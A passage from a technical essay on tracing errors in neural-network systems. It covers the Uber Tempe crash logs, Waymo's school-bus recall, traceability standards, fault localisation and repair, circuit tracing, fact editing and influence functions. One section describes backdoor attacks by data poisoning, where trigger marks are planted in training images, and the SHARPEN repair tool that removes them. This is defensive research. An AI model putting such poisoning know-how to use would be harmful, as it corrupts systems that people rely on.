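| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
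| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, the tracking history. When the label changed, it ignored the history and started again, predicting that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. The woman was walking across the lanes from left to right. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the label changed so often that the software hardly used them.

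A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would still have given the car enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 metres from the woman and travelling at 45 miles per hour. Uber had capped the car's braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a rough calculation gives a stopping distance of 42 metres.

By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause hard braking. After the pause, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system only sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Volvo, which built the car,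 had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

### How far the logs lead

These records let the investigators follow the failure from one component to the next. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no faults. The labels kept changing, each change removed the tracking history, and the predicted paths missed the car's lane, so the planning software did not brake. Uber could fix most of these problems by changing explicit rules. It kept the tracking history when a label changed, removed the one-second pause, let the braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

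The error can be traced back only as far as the labels. The NTSB attributes the failure to label the woman a pedestrian to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. That explains the wrong path better than the wrong label, since the software had a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks and so must have been able to recognise some. The NTSB gives no reason for the switches between vehicle, other and bicycle, and it does not identify the classifier as a neural network. If the classifier was one, replaying the sensor data and reading its intermediate values would not have revealed why the labels switched.

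Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The repairs listed above concern path prediction and braking, so they do not explain the correct label. The new version also contained other changes, and the simulation tested them all together. The result suggests that the new software would have avoided this crash, but it does not show what was wrong with the old labels.

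### Errors that the rest of the system hides

Uber's rule about tracking history made the labelling errors more harmful. Other software can absorb a network's errors. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, found examples of both in a system that follows a vehicle through aerial video, where each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. One network decides whether a small window of the image contains a moving vehicle, and a second locates vehicles that are close together. A Kalman filter, a conventional method for tracking, predicts the vehicle's next position from its last position and velocity. It then accepts the nearest detection $z$ if

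$$\sqrt{(z-\hat z)^{T} P^{-1} (z-\hat z)} \le 2$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted position and $P$ describes how uncertain the prediction is. In one dimension, this means that the detection has to lie within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the standard deviation is 5 pixels, the filter searches 10 pixels either way. When the network misses the vehicle, the filter continues from its own prediction and the standard deviation grows. At 12 pixels it would search 24 pixels either way, which helps it find the vehicle again but also brings other vehicles within range.

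The researchers used a testing tool to slightly alter one to four consecutive frames so that the network missed the vehicle. Some tracks left their original course. In one example, the track eventually returned to it, and altering frames 11 and 12 disturbed the track less than altering frames 5 and 6. In another, altering frames 9 and 10 disturbed the track more than altering frames 9, 10 and 11.

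Sun and colleagues attribute this last result to the components around the networks. Perhaps after two missed frames the nearest detection belonged to another vehicle, which the filter then followed, while after three missed frames that vehicle was out of range. They show individual tracks and give no overall rates, so how often a filter compensates for a network's errors is unknown. But the examples show that a correct track does not prove that the network was right. An engineer who finds an error in the network also cannot tell from the network alone whether the system will fail.

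### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo's official explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this behaviour with the old predictions.

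Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The update prioritises staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo's engineers traced the error to one release and to the interaction of two functions, which was enough to repair it. The filing does not explain why the new method misjudged these situations, or whether a network made the predictions.

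Violations continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had waited for that answer before moving, so this does not look like the fault that Waymo had repaired. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

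In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation.

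Two other Waymo recall reports are less specific about the cause. Neither shows whether the car failed to recognise what was in front of it or recognised it and chose the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with gates and chains to how the system detected them "or" how it responded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, gives the cause as wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Waymo's engineers may know more than these short public descriptions contain, and each recall may cover incidents with different causes.

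### One network in place of several

The investigators in Tempe could follow the error because the car's components passed each other labels and predicted paths. An end-to-end design replaces these components with a single network that takes in the sensor data and outputs steering and braking commands, or a path for the car. Engineers train the network as a whole, often on recordings of human driving. If Uber's car had worked this way, its logs would have held the sensor data and a series of commands that did not brake for the woman, with nothing readable in between.

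The Tempe crash also shows why engineers might want such a design. Hand-written connections between components can discard useful information, as Uber's rule discarded the woman's earlier positions. A network trained as a whole can learn to keep whatever information improves its driving, without a programmer writing a separate rule for jaywalkers. But training can also produce the equivalent of a bad rule that nobody can find by reading the code.

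One compromise is to train a single network that also outputs labels and predicted paths. Investigators would then have something like Uber's timeline. But the braking command may depend on other information inside the network, so a wrong label next to a wrong command would not prove that the label caused the command.

Engineers can also surround the network with conventional software that prevents dangerous actions. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, recommend such "safety cages" after a review of the research and workshops with the Swedish car industry. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, describe a related design in which a second classifier, simple enough to verify, takes over when the main one has low confidence. This helps only if the main classifier's confidence drops when it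 is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a difficult input may make both channels of a backup design fail at once, which makes it hard to work out how reliable each needs to be.

### From requirement to code

Safety standards are meant to prevent errors by making developers justify each part of a system in advance. In aviation, DO-178C requires a chain from high-level requirements through low-level requirements to code, with tests at both levels. A similar chain for a car's cruise control might begin with the high-level requirement to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A low-level requirement could then be that the throttle shall close if the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in two seconds. A programmer can turn that directly into code, and a tester can check it with a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres. The throttle should close, because the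 car covers 40 metres in two seconds.

Links of this kind help programmers as well as inspectors. In a contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks, half of them with links between requirements and code and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The tasks involved ordinary code, which the participants could read once they had followed a link to the right place.

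ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, grades functions from A to D by how often a hazard arises, whether a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. Stricter grades call for stricter development and checking. Borg and colleagues note that two of the standard's practices, inspecting the code and measuring how much of it the tests execute, do not suit networks. An inspector can read all the code that runs a network without learning what the network recognises. The ten inputs in *DeepXplore* were enough to execute every line. The industry experts in the workshops confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with how networks work.

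For a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians", tracing stops at the step where engineers would write low-level requirements, because if they could write them, they would not need a network. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that there are then no low-level tests either. Labelled test images can still serve as high-level tests, but nobody can expect a network to pass all of them.

Their substitutes are the training set, the network's architecture and the learning configuration. Together, these determine the finished weights, because the configuration includes the loss, the training settings and even the random seeds and software versions.

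Aravantinos and Diehl link each training image to the high-level requirement through a list of situations, which they call a domain coverage model. An entry with too many images is too broad to justify any of them, and an entry with too few is too narrow. Aravantinos and Diehl do not set thresholds for either.

Engineers can usually justify an architecture or a training setting only by showing that it worked better than the last one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore link each version of the network to its score and to the previous version. The score can reflect safety, for instance by penalizing the network for mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not for the reverse.

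### What the substitutes can justify

Before the Tempe crash, a domain coverage model could have had an entry for people pushing bicycles across a road away from a crosswalk. If that entry had contained no images, Uber would have known about the gap in its data. But Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers, and engineers who overlooked them in the design would probably have left them out of the coverage model too.

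Even an entry with thousands of images proves little about the network. An anonymous reviewer of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper objected that the model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right, because an inspector can read code linked to a requirement and judge whether it does what the requirement asks, but if the link is to images, the inspector can judge only the images. Zhao and colleagues likewise consider a data set at best an incomplete description of the problem.

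The model is more useful if engineers also use it to group their test images. If the network correctly labels all 500 new images from one entry, its error rate on images from the same source is below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. This evidence comes from the test, but the testers used the model to choose which group to examine.

The links between versions justify even less, because the overall score can improve while accuracy falls for one group. If people pushing bicycles make up 1% of the test images, accuracy on them could fall from 90% to 70% and reduce the overall score by only 0.2 percentage points. A small improvement on cars would more than offset that. Aravantinos and Diehl concede that a developer could submit only the final version and claim that the first attempt had succeeded.

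In another contribution to Antoniol and colleagues' volume, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán ask where the links from a requirement such as stopping for pedestrians should end. They suggest training examples, the inside of an interpretable network, or a safety cage. The cage offers the firmest justification, because engineers can write low-level requirements for it and trace them to ordinary code. For example, it could brake for any object in the car's path, however the network labels it. But it could not brake for an object the sensors missed. The links would also justify only the cage, not the network inside it. Ending the links inside the network would require a way to tell what its parts do.

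### Standards written for machine learning

Newer standards work gives data a larger role. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which covers safety requirements for data sets. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on a counterpart for aircraft. EASA also holds that a network's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process.

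Developers still lack some of the tools needed to meet such demands. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a network's training data as its specification, but says research is still needed on better tools for specifying and collecting those data, and on scalable methods for tracing a prediction to the image regions or training examples behind it. Some methods can prove properties of a network, but the National Academies judged that they handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than those used for perception.

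## Finding the neurons and weights behind an error, and repairing them

After tracing a failure to a network, investigators still have to find which part of the network caused it. Fault localisation, a technique developed for ordinary code, ranks the parts of a program by how likely each is to have caused a failure. In a network, the parts can be layers, neurons or single weights. With a good ranking, engineers might repair the network by changing a few weights instead of retraining all of them.

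### Why blame is hard to assign

Finding the neurons behind an error is hard because a network usually has to represent more features than it has neurons, so each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron serves many features. Suppose two neurons represent three features. Reflective stripes produce the outputs (1, 0), a pole produces (0, 1) and a wheel produces (0.7, 0.7). If stripes make the network mistake pedestrians for traffic signs, an engineer might switch off the first neuron. The network then stops responding to stripes, but a wheel now produces (0, 0.7), the same as a faint pole. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) warn in *FairFLRep* that high-level features are difficult to link to specific weights.

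A network with a wrong output may not contain a fault. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) point out in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that people introduce the faults in code, while a network's errors emerge from training and engineers expect some of them. Anyone could check a suspect line in Zeller's sorting program against the line that was actually wrong, but nobody has a comparable record of which trained weights are at fault. Researchers therefore usually judge a ranking by whether changing the top-ranked parts removes the error.

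### Mistakes in the training program

The program that trains a network can contain mistakes, such as the wrong loss function or too large a step size. Several tools look for these. Neuralint checks the program against 23 fixed rules without running it. DeepDiagnosis monitors values such as the loss and the weights during training and compares them with known symptoms of training problems. UMLAUT combines both approaches. DeepFD uses classifiers trained on runs of correct and deliberately broken programs. None of these tools would explain why a properly trained network mislabels a particular input, such as a pedestrian in a rain poncho.

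Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, compared the four tools with GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen contained planted faults, and the other nine came from questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. Recall is the share of the true faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are true faults.

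| Tool | Recall | Precision | Recall, accepting other repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 39% | 91% |
| DeepFD | 31% | 19% | 61% |
| Neuralint | 22% | 23% | 39% |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The last column comes from a search for other changes that worked at least as well as the known repair. The search found an average of 69 for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. So even in a readable program, an error can have many possible repairs, and a tool that misses the known cause may still point to a useful change.

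GPT-4 found every planted fault but only 62% of the real ones. It returned about six or seven suggestions each time, which helps recall, but its precision was also the highest. Some of the Stack Overflow questions and their answers may have been in its training data. Even so, the gap is large, and much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4.

Kim and colleagues also tested several tools on repairing the programs. GPT-4's median repair recovered as much performance as the known repair. Random search recovered 55% as much, and AutoTrainer, a repair tool with fixed rules, recovered 18%. The language models were not given the fault's location. In an early trial, pointing GPT to the faulty code had made little difference.

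Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can have faults that these tools cannot detect. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case where a program merged three layers into one for speed but kept the old layers in memory. Later training updated the old layers, which no longer affected the output, so the model's behaviour never changed, yet the loss fell and no error message appeared. The paper's tool, DEFault++, measures each component separately during training. In a study with 21 developers, it raised the share of correct repairs from 57.1% to 83.3%.

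### Counting when a neuron is active

For a trained network, the simplest ranking comes from a method for ordinary code that compares which lines run in failing and passing tests. Neurons take the place of lines. The Ochiai score of a neuron is

$$\frac{a_f}{\sqrt{F\,(a_f + a_p)}}$$

where $F$ is the number of failures, $a_f$ is the number of failures in which the neuron was active, and $a_p$ is the number of passes in which it was active. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong. A neuron active in 40 of the failures and 100 of the 950 passes scores $40/\sqrt{50 \times 140}$, or 0.48. A neuron active on every image was also active in every failure, but it scores only $50/\sqrt{50 \times 1000}$, or 0.22, because its activity does not distinguish failures from passes.

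A high score doesn't show that a neuron caused the error, only that its activity correlates with the failures. If most of the 50 failures are pedestrians in high-visibility jackets, a neuron that detects reflective stripes will score highly because those images contain stripes. It may be working correctly, with the error arising in a later layer. The score can also miss a neuron that does cause the error. If a neuron that normally detects legs stays inactive on these pedestrians, it has no failing activations and scores zero. Openja and colleagues criticise MOON, a tool that ranks neurons by their activation patterns, for relying on such correlations. To test for a cause, engineers have to change the neuron's output and see whether the label changes.

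### Following the gradient

Sohn and colleagues' tool, Arachne, ranks weights by how they affect one error. It considers only the weights that lead into the last layer and calculates two numbers for each. The gradient is how fast the loss changes with the weight. The forward impact is the weight times the output of the neuron it comes from, which is the weight's contribution to the logit.

If the network gives a pedestrian a 90% probability of being a traffic sign, the gradient for a weight leading to the traffic-sign logit is 0.9 times the output of the neuron that weight comes from.

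| Weight | Neuron's output | Value of the weight | Gradient | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Arachne drops weight C because A beats it on both measures, and keeps A and B because neither beats the other on both. The remaining weights form the Pareto front.

Arachne then searches for better values for these weights, starting with 100 candidate sets of values. In each round, it moves every candidate towards that candidate's own best values so far and the best values from any candidate. A candidate scores well if it corrects the network's output for the failing image and keeps the outputs for 200 other images correct.

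Sohn and colleagues tested this on a network for German traffic signs that they had deliberately undertrained. They made 30 attempts, each to repair one misclassified image, and counted an attempt as a success if it corrected that image and none of the 200 other images became misclassified. Arachne succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 27% when it chose weights by gradient alone and none when it chose them at random.

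Another test applied Arachne to a network that was mislabelling cats as dogs. The repair reduced these errors by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, but it did so partly by moving the boundary between the two classes, so the network now mislabelled some dogs it had previously classified correctly.

These results show that Arachne finds weights where a small change can correct the output, but the error may have begun elsewhere. If an early layer fails to separate a jacket's stripes from those on a traffic sign, Arachne can only adjust how the last layer responds to features that mix the two.

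Related tools rank weights differently but share some of this limitation. Openja and colleagues designed FairFLRep to reduce unfair treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities. It also examines only the last layer, and it prioritizes weights that matter more for errors on the disadvantaged group. NeuRecoverLite, described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), excludes weights that also affect images the network gets right.

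### Sharing out the blame

A gradient shows the effect of a tiny change in one weight while all others stay fixed, so it can miss neurons that cause an error only in combination. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by adding neurons one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

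Here $S$ is the set of neurons that come before neuron $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the output with only those neurons switched on. Suppose neuron A alone raises the traffic-sign logit by 1, neuron B alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 6. A contributes 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. B contributes 2 or 5, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to 6, and each includes half of the extra 3 that the neurons produce only together.

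Twenty neurons have more than two quintillion possible orders, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large network this way. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass and compares the network's activations with those on reference images.

The main experiments with SHARPEN, a repair tool, concern backdoors. An attacker adds training images with a small mark, such as a square in one corner, and gives them all the same label. The trained network then assigns that label to almost any image with the mark. To find the neurons responsible, SHARPEN calculates Shapley values for a marked image in both the attacked network and a clean copy. It picks the layers where the values differ most, then the neurons within those layers where they differ most.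 A search program then adjusts those neurons' weights to remove the backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

On a network for small photographs, SHARPEN reduced the backdoor's success rate by 98.7% on average and accuracy by about 1%. On a network for traffic signs, it reduced the success rate by almost 100%, and accuracy rose by 4.7%. Accuracy fell most, by 11.3%, when SHARPEN removed one type of backdoor from a larger network.

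Sun and colleagues also had the search adjust other neurons instead of the top-ranked ones. They scored each repair by the percentage reduction in the problem minus the percentage loss in accuracy. For one backdoor, the top-ranked neurons scored 98.5, random neurons −1.0 and the lowest-ranked neurons −0.1, so the ranking had clearly found neurons that mattered. In a small network that predicted incomes and treated racial groups unequally, random neurons still scored 34.8, compared with 88.4 for the top-ranked ones.

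The backdoor experiments are easier than most real cases because they rely on a clean copy of the same network. An engineer who had a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the faulty one. When a network mislabels a pedestrian in a rain poncho, engineers usually have no copy without the error to compare it with.

### Circuit tracing in language models

Rankings of neurons are hard to interpret when each neuron helps represent many features. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* therefore presents a method that works with features instead, and uses it to map the steps between a prompt and the next word in an 18-layer language model.

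The method replaces part of the model with something easier to understand. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which resemble the layers of a basic network. The researchers train a second network, the transcoder, to imitate the perceptrons while using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The model with the transcoder in place of the perceptrons is called the replacement model.

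The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected replacement behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at the values they had for the prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms. For example, a feature with an input of 5 might receive 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. To make an attribution graph, the researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, then remove the weakest arrows.

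Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies this to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This check provides the causal evidence that an Ochiai score lacks. Anyone can run similar checks with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output.

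The companion paper also traces an error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The graph suggests that the model recognised his name, which suppressed the features that normally make it decline to answer. An engineer learns much more from this explanation than from a list of suspect neurons.

In the companion paper, the researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without error terms, Anthropic's largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the prompts. Published case studies are also not representative, since they are usually the ones that worked.

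*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports more recent figures for an improved transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. The transcoder's replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a simpler design. This score measures how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through readable features rather than error terms, so more than a third of that influence was still unexplained. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important features comes from known sources, was 0.902.

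*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that processes images as well as text, though human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator, where replacing all 32 perceptrons produced similar but not identical pictures. The original method fixes the attention patterns, which hides why the model attended to a particular word. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which looks for the signals that caused the attention and doesn't use a replacement model.

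### Changing the suspect weights

Circuit tracing explains an error but does not by itself correct it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether targeted repair is better than retraining, using 16 repair methods on five image networks. Not every method worked on every network, so the averages below cover somewhat different cases.

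| What the method changes | Errors repaired | Test images newly wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, usually by retraining | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.2% |
| Selected neurons or weights | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.0% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.5% |

The first column of figures is a share of the errors and the second is a share of all test images, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose a network gets 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong. At the average rates for selected neurons, a repair would correct 73 images and break 172. Only 11 of the 63 cases in the study repaired more than 5% of the errors without any loss of accuracy, and ten of those 11 used methods that work on the whole network.

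Targeted repair also did worse on larger networks. Arachne corrected about 13% of the errors in a small network for handwritten digits, but only 0.3% in a 249-layer network for ImageNet. A repair that improves accuracy can also cause other problems. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to the failures, was among the best methods for accuracy, but it made every network it was tested on easier to fool with adversarial examples.

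Good localisation therefore predicts good repair only to a limited extent. A method that can change only a few weights has to choose them well, since repairs to randomly chosen weights failed, but the methods that repaired the most errors changed the whole network. A ranking can also identify where a change will have an effect but not what else it will break. In Arachne, Sohn and colleagues found that the full ranking repaired more of the targeted errors than the gradient alone but left overall accuracy slightly lower.

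### Repairs with a proof

None of these searches guarantees success. Provable repair does, for inputs that the engineers specify in advance. Suppose that for one mislabelled pedestrian, the traffic-sign logit exceeds the pedestrian logit by 2, and the two neurons before the last layer output 2 and 1. If engineers add $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the weights that lead from these neurons to the pedestrian logit, the label becomes correct when

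$$2d_1 + d_2 > 2$$

Each additional image the network must classify correctly adds another inequality. For a real traffic sign with outputs 0 and 3, whose correct logit leads by 3, the condition is $3d_2 < 3$. Setting $d_1 = 1.1$ and $d_2 = 0$ satisfies both inequalities. Linear programming can find the smallest change that meets thousands of such conditions, or prove that no change to these weights can.

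The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, or regions around them. Sun and colleagues tested one such method, APRNN, against adversarial examples. On a traffic-sign network, it reduced the attack's success rate by 96.7% but also reduced accuracy by 34%. On a network for small photographs, it reduced the attack's success rate by 68.6% and accuracy by 0.6%. They were comparing APRNN with their own method, so specialists might have got better results from it.

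REASSURE limits the damage by adding a small patch network that acts mainly in the region around the failing input. In the tests by You and colleagues, it caused new errors on only 0.14% of the digit images, but it also raised the success rate of adversarial attacks by about a tenth, to 89%. It worked on only two of the five networks, partly because it needs at least three basic layers in a row. A narrow patch is also less likely to help with the next pedestrian in a rain poncho, whose image may lie in a different region.

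### Editing a stored fact

In a language model, an error can be a single wrong or outdated fact. Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, a method for changing one. They locate the fact by adding noise to the subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gives its original answer. They then restore the original intermediate values one at a time to see which ones bring that answer back. These are often in the multilayer perceptrons of the middle layers.

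ROME treats the weights $W$ of one such layer as a lookup table that turns a key $k$, which represents the subject, into a value. To make the layer return a new value $v$, it sets

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

where $C$ describes how keys usually vary and helps to keep the change away from common ones. Multiplying out shows that $W'k = v$ exactly. That is the whole guarantee, and it concerns one layer and one key. The model's answer can still depend on how someone words the question.

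Editing one fact may also fail to update the facts that follow from it. If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that editing methods often fail to make such changes consistently. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models edited many times gradually forget earlier edits and lose other abilities, and then deteriorate abruptly.

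Editing is also the most direct test of whether localisation helps with repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun, 2023) compared where the noise test located each fact with how well edits worked in different layers. A fact's location gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. A change in one layer can override a fact stored in another, much as Arachne can change the last layer to correct an error that began in the first.

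## Finding the training examples behind an error

A network learns its weights from training data, so engineers can also look there for the cause of an error. If labellers marked pedestrians in high-visibility jackets as traffic signs, a list of those images would be more useful than a list of neurons, because someone could correct the labels. Training-data attribution scores each training example for its effect on a particular output. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this effect as how the prediction would change if the network had been trained without that example.

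The direct way to test whether a training example contributed to an error is to remove it, retrain the network and compare the outputs. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Testing every example in a training set of a million images takes a million training runs, or 114 years of computing at an hour per run.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Koh and Liang use influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate the result instead. They start by giving one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss:

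$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\phi) + \epsilon\, L(z,\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss on one example. If training has reached the minimum of the average loss, the gradient of that average is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, so the minimum moves to where the two gradients cancel. How far that is depends on the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian $H$ records this curvature as a grid of numbers, which show how the gradient for each weight changes when any weight moves. For a small move $\Delta$,

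$$H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the loss on the failed test image gives the estimate:

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last factor describes how strongly the training example pulls on the weights, and in which direction. It is close to zero for examples that the network already gets right with high confidence. The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, describes how little the other examples resist that pull. The first factor describes how much the resulting change in the weights affects the loss on the failed image. Koh and Liang show that the inverse Hessian is necessary. When they left it out for a model that separates handwritten ones from sevens,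 every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

Suppose a model with a single weight estimates distances by multiplying its input by that weight, and its loss is half the squared error. All 100 training examples have the input 2. The correct distance is 10 metres in each case, but one label wrongly gives 20. The best weight is then 5.05, and the model outputs 10.1. On a test example with input 2 and a true distance of 9, the error is 1.1 and the gradient is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. The gradient for the mislabelled example is 2 × (10.1 − 20) = −19.8, and the curvature is 2² = 4. The estimated change in test loss is

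$$\frac{1}{100}\times 2.2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times (-19.8) \approx -0.109$$

Retraining without the mislabeled example lowers the output to 10 and the loss from 0.605 to 0.5, a change of −0.105. The estimate is close to this change, and its negative sign correctly indicates that the example was increasing the loss.

The Hessian of a model with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of its inverse and the test gradient without building the matrix. They do this once for each failed image and reuse the result for every training example. In a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the estimated changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after retraining.

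### Why retraining often disagrees

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the consequences on a small network that classifies iris flowers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when training included a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, even the retraining results were noisy, so they were not a reliable standard for judging the estimates.

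Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found even worse agreement. They compared the estimates with retraining from the start for five networks that classify handwritten digits, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. But they argue that the estimates approximate something other than the effect of retraining, and they give three main reasons for the mismatch. The estimate starts from the trained weights, while retraining starts from the initial ones. The calculation also includes a damping term that keeps the new weights near the old ones. And engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change from retraining is due to more training.

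The question the estimates do answer, according to Bae and colleagues, is which weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\phi,\phi_s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\phi) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \phi-\phi_s\rVert^2$$

where $\phi_s$ are the finished weights and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the finished network's. In words, the network has to get worse at example $z$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The estimates' rank correlations with this quantity were between 0.52 and 0.99.

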